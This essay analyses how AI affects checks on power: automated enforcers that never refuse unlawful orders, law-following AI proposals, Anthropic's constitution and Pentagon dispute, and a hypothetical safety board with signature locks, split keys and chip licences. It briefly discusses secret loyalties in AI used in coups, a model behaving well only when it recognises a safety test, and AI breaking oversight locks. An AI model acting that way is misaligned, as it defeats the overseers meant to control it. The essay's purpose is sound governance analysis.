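South Korea's martial law failed partly because several officers delayed or ignored their orders. Software doing the same jobs might have carried out the orders. AI can therefore make a veto easier to defy by doing the work of people who might refuse. It can also weaken the veto because a safety board may have to rule on systems its members cannot evaluate.

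### Fewer people to refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone seizing power has so far needed many soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. They worry about leaders who openly build AI systems to be loyal to them, and about developers who build secret loyalties into systems that an army later adopts. They also worry that a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and gain an unmatched advantage in strategy or cyberattacks.

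An unlawful order can be much less likely to fail when fewer people are needed to carry it out. Suppose the order fails if at least three of the people who must carry it out refuse, and each refuses with probability 0.3, independently of the others. With ten people, the order fails about 62 percent of the time. If AI takes over six of the jobs and always obeys, at least three of the remaining four people must refuse, and the chance that the order fails drops to 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴, or about 8 percent.

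The four human enforcers are as brave as before. But the president in the earlier example, who obeys a court if defying it has more than a 30 percent chance of failing, would obey when there are ten human enforcers and defy the court when there are four.

People rarely decide in complete isolation, and one public refusal can prompt others. Suppose people decide publicly, one after another, and once someone has refused, each later person refuses with probability 0.6. Ten people then stop the order about 89 percent of the time, and four people about 27 percent. Publicity more than triples the smaller group's chance, but four people who can see each other's decisions are still much less likely to stop the order than ten who can't.

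A ruler can also use publicity to deter refusals. If the televised arrest of one general lowers each other person's chance of refusing to 0.1, ten people stop the order only about 7 percent of the time. An order to a computer system may have no witnesses, so others may have no visible refusal to follow.

Automation strengthens whoever can give the systems orders. In most companies that is management, but it could be the board. In 2023, OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, then reinstated him because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. If AI had been doing most of the research, the directors could have taken that threat less seriously, provided they controlled the systems and the chief executive didn't.

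### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One response is to build refusal into the systems that replace people. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents, defined as systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. In government and other high-stakes settings, an agent would have to refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The paper calls the alternative an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would get its boss into trouble.

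In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note so that a disrespectful prisoner loses the medicine that protects their eyesight. The prisoner could sue the warden for damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the civil rights statute covers only persons and the state may be immune.

Punishment also works badly on software. If a president ordered soldiers to assassinate a rival, they would have a legal duty to refuse, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out in Lawfare, and the threat of prosecution would give them a reason to do so. An AI agent has no innate fear of prison. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), participants disagreed about how well lawsuits would control companies' AI agents, but few disputed that lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than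 they deter its employees.

The proposal would therefore put legal duties on the agents themselves, without giving them the rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares this with Spain's "entities without legal personality". O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to enforce the duties, such as barring agents by law from sensitive government posts unless tests show that they follow the law, and having courts annul directives that came from an AI henchman.

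A law-following model could be a better safeguard than the people it replaces. If copies of one model do the six automated jobs, they will probably all refuse or all obey. If they refuse with probability r, the order fails with probability r + (1 − r) × 0.084. The model is as good a safeguard as the original ten people if r is about 58 percent. If r is 90 percent, the order fails 91 percent of the time.

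But a ruler who can get that one model retrained removes six potential refusals at once, whereas people have to be persuaded or replaced one by one. It is also unclear how high r could be. The workshop report notes that developers do not yet know how to make AI agents reliably do what their principals intend, and making them reliably obey the law is probably no easier.

### Who sets and interprets the rule

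Rulers who govern by emergency powers often change the law first, so an AI system that strictly follows the law would not always refuse to help them. It would probably have refused to help President Yoon close the National Assembly, because South Korea's constitution gave him no power to do so. But it would have helped enforce Ukraine's July 2025 law against its anti-corruption agencies, because that law was valid. In 2001 it might have joined the secret American wiretapping programme if it had accepted the Justice Department's opinion that it was lawful.

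O'Keefe and colleagues leave the question of interpretation open, and each answer they consider has a problem:

- If an agent relies on its own reading of the law, it may reach eccentric conclusions and act on them throughout the government.
- If it predicts what a court would decide, it has little to go on where a rule binds the executive but is unlikely ever to come before a judge.
- If it follows the president's interpretation, it offers little protection against the president.

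They also worry that a single district judge could change the behaviour of every AI agent at once, which would put enormous pressure on that judge. They suggest using a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country instead. A panel would be harder to capture, but it would not help if a ruler had already replaced most of the country's judges.

Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to consider itself one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks. Claude must never help with the most flagrant attempts. In other cases it should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power is subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether people are acting openly. Anthropic recognises that laws could change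 in ways that concentrate power, so these refusals do not depend entirely on the law.

This would cover the Ukrainian case better, but it gives more discretion to the model and to the company that trains it. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) objects that Anthropic writes its own rules, interprets them and settles any dispute about them, whereas in a state different groups write, enforce and interpret the law.

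They have good evidence from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", which conflicted with limits that Anthropic refused to drop. But a spokesperson acknowledged that models for the military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. The company's court filings also described its government models as less prone to refuse some requests, so the military, the customer with the most weapons, could get a more compliant model.

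A government can also change supplier, so one company's refusal stops very little if a competitor will do the work. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic on 27 August but left the department free to buy AI from another company. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's "supply chain risk" label in September, with one judge dissenting.

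A short public list of forbidden acts, binding on every supplier, would answer part of the objection. It might include closing a legislature, cancelling a scheduled election and defying a final court order. The company and the government could change the list only with an outside body's consent. The list should be short because AI systems that refused orders whenever they judged that a government had gone too far would hold much unelected power.

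### Boards that cannot judge the system

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that all oversight assumes the overseers are roughly similar in ability to whatever they oversee. Rost divides accountability into transparency, answerability (having to justify decisions to somebody) and sanctions. If one of these is weak, the others still work. For example, a central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators with staff economists can still question its governor, check whether inflation is on target and eventually appoint somebody else.

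Rost expects disclosure, justification and sanctions to fail together when an AI system is far more capable than its overseers. The overseers would not understand what the developer disclosed and could not tell a good justification from a bad one. They would not know when a sanction was due, and the system might be able to evade it anyway.

Suppose each of the three parts would catch a dangerous decision 60 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 6.4 percent of the time (0.4³). If they always fail together, they miss it 40 percent of the time, the same as one part alone.

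Rost's argument is mainly about an AI system with authority to govern, though Rost thinks the same pattern can appear wherever systems advance faster than the tools for understanding them. A safety board with a veto before release has an important advantage over Rost's overseers because it can refuse to approve a model it does not understand. The veto still works as a sanction, at least if the company and the model can't get around it.

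But the veto becomes very crude when the board's members cannot tell which models are dangerous. Suppose two models out of 20 are. Refusing all 20 would block 18 safe models, while approving ten at random would release one dangerous model on average. A board that refused everything would also face strong pressure to relent or give up its powers. So Rost is probably right that the checks become much less useful at the same time, but they need not all disappear.

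Overseers can sometimes judge a result without following the reasoning behind it. A large trial can show whether a drug reduces deaths even if nobody knows how it works, and a simple computer program can check a mathematical proof that no person could have found. Rost accepts that a good track record might justify some trust, but warns that a very capable system could influence the measures people use to judge it. For example, a model might recognise a safety test and behave well only during it. A track record is also little help with a disaster that has never happened.

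Some of the difficulty is ordinary secrecy, which law can address. Rost gives the example of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit more crimes. Its developer treated its workings as a trade secret, and in 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use it in sentencing, with warnings about its limits. A statute could have required the developer to disclose how the program worked, but it could not make a system's reasoning understandable if no human were capable of following it.

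The board could ask other AI systems to examine the model. Rost suggests that several systems with different objectives might check one another, rather than relying on one. This works only if the systems make different mistakes. An evaluator built by the same company with similar data and methods may well miss the same danger.

Critics could object that Rost's standards guarantee the conclusion, since standards drawn from democratic theory will exclude any authority that citizens can't understand. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission. The reply is fair, but a few short examples can't show how large the gap must be before the checks fail together. Since nobody knows how large that is, a board needs a way to answer "we cannot tell" and a rule that treats this answer as a refusal.

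### An invented board of seven

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose vetoes over the military use of AI research, with narrow triggers, collective decisions, a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. In their simple model of the benefit, responsibility weakens as it passes through more organisations. With six organisations and their default figures, only 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 13 percent, of responsibility is enforceable. Adding a veto raises this to 100 percent, but only because they assume that people obey it. They acknowledge elsewhere that hostile actors could capture a veto.

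Suppose a ruler tries hard to defeat an independent oversight body. In an invented country, a single company builds the most advanced AI, and the company needs a Safety Board's signature for each major training run and each release. The board has seven members, and a signature requires four votes.

To make members hard to replace, the law lets no person or institution appoint more than two of them. Terms last seven years, with one ending each year. Only a court can remove a member, who keeps the seat until the court rules. A president who controls two seats still needs two more votes, and even one who controlled every appointment would need four years to gain a majority. But the removal rule depends on the courts, and a legislature that can dismiss judges overnight, as El Salvador's did, can soon remove board members too. The president might also frighten members into changing their votes,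 without replacing anyone.

The clause against exemptions covers every training run above a fixed amount of computing and every use of a new model outside testing, including use by the company's own staff or the army. It has no exception for national security, and board members have clearance to see secret projects. In an emergency, any three members can approve a use for 14 days, but only a normal vote of four can extend that approval or approve the same use again.

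The company will still look for ways around the definition. If the threshold is 100 units of computing, it might train a model in two runs of 60, so the law counts all the computing used for one model. Technical progress is harder to deal with. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a run that takes 100 units now will take 25 in two years and escape review. The board can lower the threshold on its own, but each time it does, it will spend more time reviewing harmless models.

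A trust funds the board and holds five years of its budget, and neither the government nor the company controls the trust. The company must also give the board computing power equal to 2 percent of what the company itself uses, so that the board's capacity for testing grows with the models. The board's staff can read the company's records directly, and company employees can talk to the staff without asking a manager. The time limit for a decision starts only when the board has everything it requested.

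This would have protected the board from the budget cut that helped push out Chile's comptroller. It does much less about the gap in ability, because the board can request only the information it knows to ask for, and a company might train a model on computers the board has never heard of. A rule against punishing employees who speak up also does not stop a manager from finding another reason to dismiss them.

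Changing the board's founding law requires a two-thirds vote in each of two successive legislatures, with an election in between and no vote during an emergency. This rule could also protect a board captured by an outgoing government, so the law lets two-thirds of the legislature override a single refusal after the board has published its reasons. A ruler with that many seats could override every refusal, but only in public and one model at a time.

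The last clause is meant to stop a ruler from defying the board. The company's computers will not start a major run or export a finished model without digital signatures from four members, and helping to get around this lock is a crime. A ruler who ignores the board therefore needs skilled engineers who are willing to risk prison. AI probably weakens this clause more than any other, because AI systems might be able to break the lock and the threat of prison doesn't deter them. Soldiers could also force four members to sign. Once somebody has copied a model to unlocked computers, anyone with access can use it without the signatures.

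### If the board does not answer

So far the company has needed a signature to proceed, so it can't proceed if the board does nothing. Suppose the law instead let it proceed after 30 days unless four members voted against. Then the company could proceed if the board did nothing. With a full and active board, the difference would usually be minor.

Suppose the president has kept three seats empty and has one ally on the board, alongside three independent members. If a release is blocked unless the board approves it, all four sitting members must sign, so any one of the independents can stop it. If a release goes ahead unless the board votes to block it, the three independents can't stop it without the ally, because blocking takes four votes.

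As with the quorum rules discussed earlier, a ruler gains from empty seats only where the board's silence counts as approval. Where silence counts as refusal, the ruler has to find four supporters and get them appointed, which takes longer and attracts more attention. The default also matters when a board can't understand a model, because its uncertainty delays the release only if silence counts as refusal.

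Blocking requests until the board rules on them can cause expensive delays. Suppose the company makes 20 requests a year, one of which would cause a $1 billion disaster, and an overworked board misses its deadline on four of them at random. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the expected damage is 4/20 of $1 billion, or $200 million. If a missed deadline blocks the request, and each of the four waits three more months at $10 million a month, the delay costs $120 million. Blocking is the better rule here if the late reviews catch the dangerous model. If the disaster would cost less than $600 million, approval by default would be cheaper.

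Blocking can also be dangerous when the company needs to act quickly to make a system safer. Nobody should need four signatures to pause a training run, withdraw a model or go back to a version the board already approved. A security fix that changes the model is harder to classify, because a company could hide new abilities in it. The 14-day emergency approval is a reasonable compromise for such fixes.

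Members of a blocking board might also hold up a decision to get favours. The law could let the company ask a court to order a decision by a certain date, but not let the court choose the outcome. If the members then said they could not judge the model, the law would treat that as a refusal and require them to explain publicly what evidence they lacked.

### Keys and licences in several countries

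All seven members of the hypothetical board live under one government, which can arrest them. If people in other countries shared technical control, some of the enforcers would be harder for a ruler to reach. Ukraine's foreign funders played a similar role in 2025, though they controlled money rather than technology.

One method is to encrypt a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and divide the key among holders in several countries so that a set number of them must cooperate to decrypt the weights. Another is to build chips that run large AI systems only with a licence that must be renewed. O'Keefe and colleagues compare such chips with the iPhone, whose hardware lets Apple control which apps people can install. They suggest chips that would run only AI agents certified as law-following, and a law requiring the government to use those chips.

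Suppose five countries each hold part of a key, and the developer's own government agrees to every request. Each of the other four independently has a 20 percent chance of agreeing to an unlawful request and a 10 percent chance of failing to agree to a lawful one.

| Holders who must agree | Unlawful request succeeds | Lawful request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 18% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 5% |
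| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 34% |

Requiring four holders instead of three prevents most of the remaining abuse but adds a moderate amount of deadlock. Requiring all five makes the system nearly useless for ordinary work. It also causes the longest delays, because every request waits for the slowest country.

These figures assume that the foreign holders decide independently. If all four depended on the same ally for their defence and always voted together, an unlawful request would succeed 20 percent of the time under any of the three rules. A holder could also consent in exchange for a trade deal, or refuse a safe model to help its own companies. Giving some key shares to courts or independent regulators, as well as governments, would reduce these risks but not eliminate them.

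A key divided among several holders protects a model only while the model is encrypted. If the holders decrypt it on ordinary computers in the ruler's territory, someone there can copy it, so the weights would have to stay encrypted everywhere except inside secure chips. Those chips might not resist a government with physical possession of them and plenty of time. A country that makes its own advanced chips could also build them without any lock.

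Licences avoid part of this problem because they expire. With a 90-day licence, a ruler could keep using a system for up to three months after the other countries refused to renew it, which is longer than many coups take. A three-day licence would leave much less time, but a holiday or a network failure could delay renewal and shut down hospitals that depend on the same chips. An office that could switch off AI in several countries would also attract anyone seeking control, so no single government should be able to order it to refuse a licence.
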